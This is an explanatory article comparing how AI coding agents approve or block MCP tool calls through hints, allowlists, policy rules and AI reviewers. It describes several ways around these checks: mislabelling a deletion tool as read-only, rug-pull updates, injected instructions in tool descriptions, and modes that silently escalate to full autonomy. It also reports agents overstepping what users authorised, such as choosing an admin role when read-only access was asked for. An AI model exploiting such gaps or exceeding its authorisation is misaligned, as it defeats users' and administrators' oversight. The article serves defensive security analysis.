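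Cline is a coding agent whose developers also offer the Cline SDK, a kit for building other applications. The kit has the opposite default. Cline's *permission handling* warns that a tool runs without approval if the developer hasn't set a policy for it. In Cline's sample code, the developer sorts tools by name into a read list and a write list, and requires approval for tools on the write list. The developer has to do this sorting, which `readOnlyHint` could have done.

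### Rules about hints in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lets users write rules that depend on a tool's annotations, so users can choose how the hints affect whether the agent asks for approval.

Each rule has conditions, a decision and a priority. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* lists the possible conditions, which include the server, the tool's name, the inputs, the approval mode and a field called `toolAnnotations`. The decision is to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. This rule lets the tracker's read-only tools run without a prompt:

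```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "tracker"
toolName = "*"
toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }
decision = "allow"
priority = 100
```

Because the rule names a server, the user can trust the tracker's labels without trusting those from other servers, which is close to MCP's trust rule. Setting one connector's read-only group to "Always allow" in the Claude apps has a similar effect. Hungerford and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no MCP client let users filter tools by hint, but by August Gemini CLI's source code supported matching rules to annotations.

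A condition matches only if the tool's annotations contain the value in the rule. This is safe for a rule that allows tools with `readOnlyHint = true`, because the user still gets a prompt for an unannotated tool. A rule that denies every tool with `destructiveHint = true` is much weaker because it misses a deletion tool without annotations, as Codex's `destructive_enabled` switch does. Hints are therefore better for permitting safe tools than for blocking dangerous ones.

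Without a rule like this, the hints have little documented effect. Gemini CLI decides whether to ask for confirmation based on the server's trust setting and the user's preferences. Each server has a single trust switch, which bypasses the confirmation dialogs, according to Glama's *Gemini CLI MCP Server Configuration Guide*. The built-in policies generally allow read-only tools, but Google's examples are Gemini CLI's own tools, such as `read_file`.

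Plan Mode, which is for researching a change before making it, is the clearest case. It permits only read-only MCP tools, and Gemini CLI's *Plan Mode* says the user still has to confirm each one by default. For people who find this tedious, the guide offers a rule like the one above that applies only in Plan Mode.

When several rules match, Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest score, which is the number of the rule's *tier*, or source, plus the rule's own priority divided by 1,000. Built-in rules are in tier 1, users' rules in tier 4 and administrators' rules in tier 5. A user's rule with priority 100 scores 4.1, so any administrator's rule overrides it. Projects also have a tier, but it currently doesn't work, so a downloaded project can't loosen the rules as Cursor's project file might.

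Approval modes complicate this:

- A rule that names no mode also applies in Plan Mode. If the user has allowed the whole tracker this way, `delete_project` can run while the agent is supposedly only planning.
- Choosing "Allow for all future sessions" in Plan Mode approves the tool in every mode. The same choice in the default mode doesn't carry over to Plan Mode.
- In an unattended run, Gemini CLI treats "ask the user" as a refusal. But if the run starts in Plan Mode and the agent finishes its plan, Gemini CLI switches to YOLO mode, which approves all tools.

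A developer who starts an unattended run in Plan Mode because it sounds safe could therefore end up in the most permissive mode. A user's rule denying `delete_project` should still apply, because it outranks the built-in rule that approves everything.

Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026, so fewer people can now use these rules.

### Docker Agent's three labels

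Docker Agent, a program for running AI agents from configuration files, uses hints without any rule from the user. According to Docker's *Permissions*, it labels each tool call safe, destructive or unknown. A call is safe if the tool has a read-only annotation and destructive if it has a destructive one. If no permission rule has settled the call, the result depends on the session's safety mode:

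| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `balanced` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `restricted` | Runs | Refuses | Refuses |
| `autonomous` | Runs | Runs | Runs |

If nobody has chosen a mode, the session runs read-only tools and asks about the rest, as in `balanced`. On the sample tracker, only `search_issues` runs without a prompt. The unannotated `export_report` counts as unknown, and `add_comment`, which changes data but isn't destructive, presumably does too.

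The destructive and unknown columns are identical for Docker Agent, so a tool's author can't avoid a prompt by leaving `destructiveHint` off a deletion tool, as they can in Codex's `auto` mode. But Docker Agent also treats posting a comment the same as a deletion.

Docker Agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, whereas Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also puts ask before allow. If a user copied into Docker Agent a Claude Code setup that allows the whole tracker but asks about `delete_project`, the allow rule would match first and the deletion would run without a prompt. Docker advises narrowing the allow rule, which here means listing the other three tools by name.

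Choosing any mode other than `strict` also overrides the ask rules in Docker Agent's configuration files. In `autonomous` mode, an ask rule for `delete_project` in those files has no effect, although one that the user sets during the session still triggers a prompt. Pressing A at any confirmation prompt switches the session to `autonomous` mode. A user who does this to stop prompts about comments also approves every later deletion that no other rule catches.

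In Docker Agent, an agent's author can also set a default safety mode, including `autonomous`, and the user may have downloaded that agent from the internet. The author's default applies only if the user hasn't chosen a mode, so setting one in the global settings overrides it.

### goose combines the hint with a model

The open-source agent goose has a Smart Approval mode that runs low-risk actions and asks the user about others. According to its guide to the modes, sorting tools into reads and writes is a best effort, "interpreted by your LLM provider". The guide doesn't mention MCP hints, so going by it alone, goose seems to rely on a model to classify tools.

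*Agent Permission Gates Research* (2026), a set of notes on a personal website, examined one version of goose's code from August. In Smart Approval, a `readOnlyHint` of true counts in favour of running the tool, and a model can also identify calls that only read. The notes criticise goose for trusting the hint "too strongly", which suggests that a true hint can be enough without the model's agreement. If so, a malicious author could get a deletion tool past Smart Approval by falsely labelling it read-only.

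For a tool like `export_report`, which has no hint, the result depends on the model. The model might classify the tool as read-only based on its name and inputs, and goose would then avoid the needless prompt that a strict rule produces. Under its instructions, the model should treat an ambiguous request as not read-only. If it doesn't return a proper answer, goose approves nothing.

Users can override this for individual tools. The three levels in goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* are "Always Allow", "Ask Before" and "Never Allow".

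How much this protects a user depends on whether Smart Approval is on. In April 2026, goose started in autonomous mode, which let it use extensions and delete files without approval. Releasebot's *goose Release Notes* (2026) records that since version 1.54.0, released on 8 October, goose has asked users to choose a mode during first setup. A week later, version 1.55.0 removed the old agent loop, the part of the program that runs the model and its tools, and changed which component checks tool calls. The August notes may therefore no longer describe how goose combines the hint with the model's judgement.

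### What a tool's name leaves out

An approval for `tracker:search_issues` says nothing about what the tool does. When the user saves it, the search may be harmless, but the server's author can later change several things without renaming the tool:

- **Its behaviour.** The author replaces the code behind the tool. On a remote server this takes effect without the user installing anything, and the definition that the host receives may look exactly the same.
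- **Its description.** The model reads this text, so an attacker could add instructions to it, such as an order to include passwords in every search.
- **Its inputs.** A new field might let the same tool close the issues it finds.
- **Its hints.** An honest author might change `readOnlyHint` from true to false when the tool gains the ability to write.

A deliberate switch of this kind is called a *rug pull*. The developer offers a useful tool, waits for users to approve it permanently, and then makes it harmful. An honest update can also leave users running a version they wouldn't have approved.

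Microsoft says that when an MCP server notifies Visual Studio that its tool list has changed, Visual Studio resets earlier tool permissions and fetches the list again to prevent rug pulls. The user then has to approve the tools again, even if the only change was a corrected spelling mistake.

This works only if the server sends the message. A malicious author has no reason to send it, and changing only the code behind a tool leaves the tool list unchanged. Microsoft doesn't say whether Visual Studio compares old and new definitions itself, such as when it restarts. So the reset is more reliable for honest updates than for the attacks it is meant to stop.

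Cursor's permissions reference, Gemini CLI's policy guide, Docker's permissions page and goose's guide to tool permissions don't mention resetting approval when an approved tool changes. Any of these products may have an undocumented check, but users have no published reason to expect a new prompt.

A host could detect changes to a tool's definition by saving a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from its text, with the user's approval. If the description, inputs or hints changed, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the host could ask the user again without waiting for the server to announce the change. *Agent Permission Gates Research* recommends tying approvals to the server's identity and to a fingerprint of the tool's schema. Neither can detect a change in a remote server's code, which the host can't access.

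Names also identify servers poorly. A Cursor allowlist entry uses the name the user gave the server in a configuration file and doesn't include the web address or program that name refers to. The entry alone therefore can't distinguish the original tracker from a replacement with the same name.

Renaming a tool usually causes the opposite problem, an unnecessary prompt. If the tracker's author changes `search_issues` to `find_issues`, an exact allowlist entry stops matching and the user has to approve the same harmless search. A rename can be dangerous when the list contains exceptions to automatic approval, as in the Cline SDK. Suppose a developer requires approval for `delete_project` and the author renames it `remove_project`. The new name has no policy, so if the SDK's automatic approval covers MCP tools as well as built-in ones, the deletion runs without asking the user.

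According to Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, MCP tools in agents that developers build on its platform default to `always_ask`, so that a tool the server adds later can't run without approval. But in Cursor, an entry such as `tracker:*` would cover the new tool immediately.

Approvals saved by tool name also apply whatever the inputs are, as in Codex, but Gemini CLI and Docker Agent let users limit a rule to certain inputs. In Docker Agent, the allow rule `delete_project:project=test*` would cover only projects whose names begin with "test", provided that the tool's input for the project name is called `project`. Someone has to write such a rule by hand. The August notes describe code in goose for saving approvals together with their inputs, but it seemed to be unused.

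Before version 1.61.1, an exported goose session could also include saved tool approvals, and tools could then run automatically when another person loaded the session. That version, released on 26 November, drops the approvals when a user imports a session, according to Releasebot.

### Entries that had no effect

Configuration files for MCP servers look much alike across hosts, so users may copy settings from one to another. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass "Accept" prompt) in Antigravity?*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a small server that logs the agent's work. Antigravity, Google's newer coding agent, asked for approval for every call to the server's `log_interaction` tool. The user added an `alwaysAllow` entry for the tool to the server's settings, the method used in Cline and its relative Roo Code, but Antigravity ignored the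 entry and kept asking for approval.

The thread has no reply, and there is no good evidence of a later fix. Another forum post, *Permission Implicit Coverage*, shows that the Antigravity editor has "Always Allow" and "Always Ask" lists, but its examples are file actions. In *Antigravity IDE won't consistent interact with built-in browser*, a user quotes the agent as saying it found permissions for a named MCP server. An agent's description of its own settings is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show how a user could approve a single MCP tool.

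Antigravity's fault was ignoring the entry without a warning. Google hadn't promised that Antigravity would recognise it, so this wasn't over-prompting. In *Atlassian MCP autoApprove*, a Cursor user similarly found that setting `autoApprove` to true for a server made no difference. Both users only got unwanted prompts, but if a host silently ignored a copied entry meant to block a tool such as `delete_project`, the user might believe the tool was unavailable when it wasn't. Gemini CLI has a similar problem with its own format. Its documentation warns that an underscore in a server's name can make security policies fail silently.

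Cursor users have also reported problems with correctly formatted allowlist entries. The most careful report is *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, by Mike_Hitchcock, who tested Cursor's command-line agent in August 2026. The allowlist contained `Shell(git)`, `Mcp(jira:getJiraIssue)` and `Mcp(jira:*)`. A Git command ran without a prompt, but Cursor asked before every call to the Jira server, even after a restart. Mike_Hitchcock also showed that Cursor rewrote the settings file after each approval without changing its contents, so it was saving an approval that was already there.

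Cursor replied that the cause was the company's centrally managed MCP settings, which replaced the user's personal allowlist for MCP tools but not for shell commands. The administrator had to give the server the same name in the company's settings as in the user's file. Cursor's prompt still offered an "AllowList" button that couldn't work, and Cursor agreed that the prompt shouldn't offer it.

That explanation doesn't cover every report. In *MCP Allowlist not working*, the saved allowlist entry began with the server's name, `user-google-sheets-mcp`, but the agent called the tool without that name, so the two didn't match. In *Allowlist not allowlisting* and *For every request to MCP Cursor asks me to confirm run*, replies from Cursor described repeated prompts as a known issue. The replies are good evidence of over-prompting, because the company confirmed that saved approvals should have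 worked, but they don't show how many users were affected.

The suggested workarounds were broader than the approvals that had failed. One reply recommended a mode that approves all MCP calls. Another recommended running tools automatically in a sandbox, which can't restrict what a remote server does. The reply to Mike_Hitchcock mentioned an unrestricted mode but warned that it grants broad permissions. A user who only wanted to read Jira issues without a prompt could end up letting the agent edit or delete them without asking.

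### A comparison of five agents' source code

*Agent Permission Gates Research* compares how Codex, Gemini CLI, goose, OpenCode and Hermes Agent match approval rules, how long approvals last and what happens when nobody is there to answer. The comparison is based on source code copied on 8 August 2026, and the notes record the exact version of each agent so that others can check the findings.

The agents differ most in unattended runs. Codex and Gemini CLI refuse any call that needs approval. OpenCode does too, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. Goose refuses these calls in its approval modes but runs everything in its autonomous mode. Hermes Agent often approves calls automatically in unattended runs, so a script that safely stops under Codex might go ahead and change data under Hermes.

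In OpenCode, as in goose, a saved approval for an MCP tool covers every call to that tool, whatever the inputs. An "always" approval in OpenCode lasts until the program restarts and applies to other sessions, although the interface suggests that it covers only one. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so a broad allow rule near the end of the list can override an earlier block. Gemini CLI uses rule order to settle conflicts between rules of equal priority, so a user can make a block hold by giving it a higher priority number than any allow rule.

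The notes are one person's reading of the code, and they include no test of the agents on the same calls. They are useful for finding rules that the documentation omits, such as goose's reliance on `readOnlyHint`. They can't show how often each agent asks the user, or whether a setting on the company's servers changes the result.

The author advises that an annotation may lead a host to be more careful but shouldn't be enough to skip a prompt. Most hosts that use hints are less strict. Docker Agent's default, goose's Smart Approval and the strict gate in GitHub's runtime all don't follow this advice. If they did, users of a well-labelled server would see a prompt for every search until they saved an approval, which is roughly how Cursor's Allowlist mode works.

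### The four sample tools in Cursor and Gemini CLI

The table applies to interactive sessions with the tracker's original hints and no administrator rules. In the last row, the rule that denies destructive tools has a higher priority than the one that allows the server.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Allowlist mode, empty list | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
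| Cursor, `tracker:search_issues` listed | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Cursor, `tracker:*` listed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Gemini CLI, default mode, no rules | Probably asks | Probably asks | Probably asks | Probably asks |
| Gemini CLI, default mode, tracker's read-only tools allowed | Runs | Probably asks | Probably asks | Probably asks |
| Gemini CLI, Plan Mode, no rules | Asks | Refuses | Refuses | Probably refuses |
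| Gemini CLI, tracker allowed, destructive tools denied | Runs | Runs | Unavailable | Runs |

The second and fifth rows, which look almost the same, would differ after an update. Suppose the tracker's author changes `search_issues` so that it also closes old issues, and correctly sets `readOnlyHint` to false. Once Gemini CLI has the new definition, the user's rule no longer matches and the agent should ask. Cursor's entry still matches the name, so the tool keeps running without a prompt. If the author adds a second read-only tool instead, Gemini CLI runs it without asking, while Cursor asks until the user adds it to the list.

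## AI reviewers that decide on approvals in place of fixed rules

A saved approval for a tool's name and a risk hint both apply to every call to that tool, but a call's risk also depends on its inputs and on what the user asked for. Several hosts now let an AI reviewer, a second model, judge individual calls in place of the user.

Suppose a company has a bot that reads comments on the sample tracker and releases new software to customers when somebody writes "/deploy". An agent that calls `add_comment` with the text "Reproduced on version 3.2" leaves a harmless note, but calling it with "/deploy" changes the software that customers use. The hints are the same for both calls, and `destructiveHint: false` is accurate because the tool only adds a comment. A rule based on the tool's name or hints must therefore treat both calls the same way.

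A model that reads the conversation can take into account whether the user asked for a release, which a fixed rule that looks for "/deploy" in a comment can't do. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks comments that act as commands to automation, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. The user can clear many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous.

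Codex's Auto-review, VS Code's Assisted permissions and ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" level also rely on a model.

### Approval fatigue

A person who reads a prompt can also judge the inputs and purpose of a call, but many people seem to stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

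People also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar habits at OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A sizable minority of staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything.

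### What each reviewer sees

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | VS Code Assisted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP calls it judges | Those that no permission rule has settled | Those that need approval under the tool's hints or approval mode | Every call |
| What it sees | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | Short transcript with tool outputs, and the proposed call | Not documented |
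| Risk hints as an input | Not listed | Not listed, but hints help select the calls | Not documented |
| After it declines | Agent looks for another way; repeated blocks bring back prompts | Agent looks for another way; repeated denials end the turn | User decides |

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, makes a yes-or-no decision on a tool call. If the filter flags the call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides.

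Anthropic removes Claude's messages and the results of tool calls from what this reviewer reads. Claude therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and hostile text in a web page or an issue can't reach it directly. But this also means the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If Claude calls `delete_project` on a project the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found the name in a search result or made it up.

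Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The reviewer caught the most overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. These tests covered the checks that Claude Code itself sends, whereas in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the calls.

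Codex's reviewer does read tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, and OpenAI says it can occasionally run its own read-only checks. It could therefore confirm that a project name came from a search, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Neither reviewer sees the agent's private reasoning.

None of the three vendors lists risk hints among its reviewer's inputs. Codex uses the hints earlier, to help determine which calls need approval.

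Claude Code probably doesn't use `readOnlyHint` to skip the reviewer. Its guide says read-only actions run without review, but its examples are built-in operations such as file searches. Anthropic's engineering article also lists "external tool integrations" among the calls that go to the reviewer.

A separate model-based check scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction. This scan doesn't depend on a label, unlike the review of results in VS Code's older harness.

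### Fixed rules around the reviewer

Claude Code applies deny rules, ask rules, allow rules and the server author's interaction flag before it consults the reviewer. So if the user has saved an approval for `add_comment`, the "/deploy" comment runs without review. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends only the allow rules that could let Claude run arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command, and restores them when the user leaves that mode.

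Administrators can also choose between firm and soft limits. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a developer's own exception can override an organisation's "soft" block inside the reviewer, because the two lists are combined. Such an exception can't override a deny rule in centrally managed settings.

A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't comment on customer issues", and the reviewer will block calls that cross them. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for these limits at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

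Auto-review has an AI reviewer answer Codex's approval requests in place of a person, and leaves the sandbox and approval policy unchanged. VS Code lets an organisation disable Assisted permissions, but its guide doesn't explain whether this level can approve a tool that the user has barred from automatic approval. Users who depend on that restriction should stay at Manual permissions.

When Claude Code's reviewer blocks a call, Claude gets a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In an unattended run, the blocked call doesn't execute, but Claude keeps working. Claude Code also denies a call if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict.

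After a denial, Codex tells its agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and it ends the turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied call for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. Claude Code is similarly strict about sending secrets or private code to outsiders, which requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally. VS Code instead asks the user about every call the judge doesn't approve, which keeps a person involved but doesn't help when nobody is there to answer.

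### "Needs approval" in the Claude apps' Auto mode

The Claude apps also have an Auto mode, and it changes the meaning of the connector settings. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* mostly confirms Hartherz's warning that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in that mode:

| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Asks | Refuses |
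| Auto | Runs unchecked, unless marked destructive | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Asks | Refuses |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks | Refuses |

Hartherz is right that no person has to approve an ordinary call, but the note leaves out the automated check, which can block a risky call or lead Claude to ask the user. The "Needs approval" label is misleading for someone who chose it expecting to see each call. More people will run into this because Anthropic began making Auto the default on Pro, Max and Team plans in late October. Most Enterprise plans still start in Manual.

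In Auto mode, a model reviews calls to tools set to "Needs approval". Tools set to "Always allow" usually run without review by the model or the user, unless their connector marks them as destructive, in which case Claude still checks the call or asks the user. So `destructiveHint` has an effect in Auto mode that it lacks on the settings page.

Anthropic's wording covers only tools that the connector marks as destructive, so a deletion tool without hints presumably runs without review on "Always allow", as it does in Codex's `auto` mode. Claude used to review more tools. The table in *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), from a workshop for Grupo Salinas, shows Claude reviewing every write or delete tool on "Always allow". Under the current rule, Claude doesn't review `add_comment`.

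The workshop's table has no "Always ask" column either. With this setting, which Anthropic is introducing gradually, Claude is designed to ask before each use of the tool, even in Skip mode. Many users will have expected this behavior from "Needs approval". Users can choose "Always ask" for a tool on the connector's Permissions tab, under Customize > Connectors. The user's answer replaces the automated check, so a call approved in haste gets no other review.

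"Always ask" has gaps of its own:

- Choosing "Always allow" later, for the tool or for its whole group, overrides it.
- It covers one tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another without asking.
- Research and Dispatch don't fully support it yet.
- A scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's settings take priority, so members may not see Auto mode. Anthropic's table lists no exception for tools that an administrator has set to "Needs approval". An administrator who wants a person to approve every deletion in the apps would be safer turning off Auto mode, which removes it from members' menus, or blocking the tool.

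### Which sample calls reach a reviewer

In this table, the tracker has its original hints, there are no saved rules beyond those named, and the Claude apps are used with a personal account. "Reviewed" means a model decides whether the call can go ahead.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Probably reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
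| Claude apps, Auto, "Needs approval" | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Claude apps, Auto, "Always allow" | Runs | Runs | Reviewed or asks | Runs |
| Codex, `auto` with Auto-review | Runs | Runs | Reviewed | Runs |
| Codex, `writes` with Auto-review | Runs | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| VS Code, Assisted permissions | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |

In the third and fourth rows, the "/deploy" comment runs without review because the tool's author correctly marked the tool as non-destructive. A reviewer that considers a call's inputs can't help if the host uses hints to decide which calls to send for review.

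### How many prompts a reviewer removes

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. The exact ratio depends on very few events, and people outside OpenAI may have different sandboxes and do different work.

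Anthropic's two articles give no comparable count of prompts removed. They report that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May contained a denial. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The evidence would be stronger if Gusto had reported how many of those denials were correct.

### How often reviewers are wrong

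Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their reviewers on their own employees' work and on collections of dangerous actions. A missed action is a harmful one that the reviewer lets through.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real calls by employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
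| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Codex, requests that employees had approved | Not measured | 0.9% |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7%, or 9.8% with more attack types | Not measured |

The 17% is the most realistic of the miss rates, because the actions came from actual sessions in which an employee had refused the call or somebody flagged it later. It is also the least precise, because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

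Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter by using only the fast filter, which missed just 6.6% of the overeager actions but stopped 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage removes most of those needless stops but lets more overeager actions through.

The figures for harmless actions are hard to compare because Codex's 0.9% is a share of requests that had already reached the sandbox boundary, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of ordinary tool calls. Some of the requests that OpenAI's employees approved may also have been risky, in which case the reviewer was right to stop them.

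VS Code's guide gives no figures for Assisted permissions and warns only that the judge can make mistakes. GitHub was still adjusting a feature of the same name in Copilot CLI in late November. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a change that avoids needless prompts when Copilot stops a process it started. OpenAI has published no error rates for ChatGPT's "low-risk" judgement either, and Anthropic says that the August measurements apply to Claude Code and not to the apps.

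### Reviewers compared with people

Those miss rates matter less if people approve dangerous commands more often than AI reviewers do. For the August article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt caused no harm.

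Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the other 110. The testers' refusal rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them. The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The study used shell commands, so it doesn't show how carefully people would read a prompt asking to delete a project from a tracker.

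Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions even if the approval prompts worked well.

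Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each against Claude Code and Codex. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

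The zero result is weak evidence about Anthropic's reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. Auto-review seems to have made a larger difference for Codex, but full access also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of that difference. The attacks reached both agents through browser tools on an MCP server, and Anthropic doesn't report those tools' annotations. If the tools had no annotations, Codex's `auto` mode may have run some calls without sending them to the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

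### Predictable rules or a sensitive reviewer

An advantage of fixed rules is that people can read them and know the result. An administrator who denies `delete_project` can test the rule once and rely on it, regardless of why the agent makes the call. An AI reviewer might decide differently after a model update, and in most Claude Code sessions it explains its decision only by naming the rule it matched. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". They add that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

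Supporters of AI reviewers can answer that users can predict which calls a fixed rule covers, but not always what those calls will do. A user who allows every Python command, for example, has almost no idea what the rule will permit. A rule that requires asking the user every time is only as dependable as the user's answers, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught one in seven dangerous commands.

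The case for an AI reviewer is strongest when a call is dangerous because it doesn't match the user's request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. No hint could have revealed it, because the same call would have been right for a user who wanted a new administrator. But the reviewer has to interpret what the user meant, and Anthropic found that most of its misses occurred there. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

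Claude Code applies fixed rules first and sends the reviewer only the calls those rules don't decide. *Auto Mode*, the guide to a similar feature in the coding agent Qwen Code, describes the same arrangement. A Claude Code user with the sample tracker could put `delete_project` on the ask list, allow `search_issues`, and leave `add_comment` to the reviewer, which would then see the text of every comment before Claude posts it. The drawback of allowing `search_issues` is that the reviewer would no longer check whether a query contains something private.
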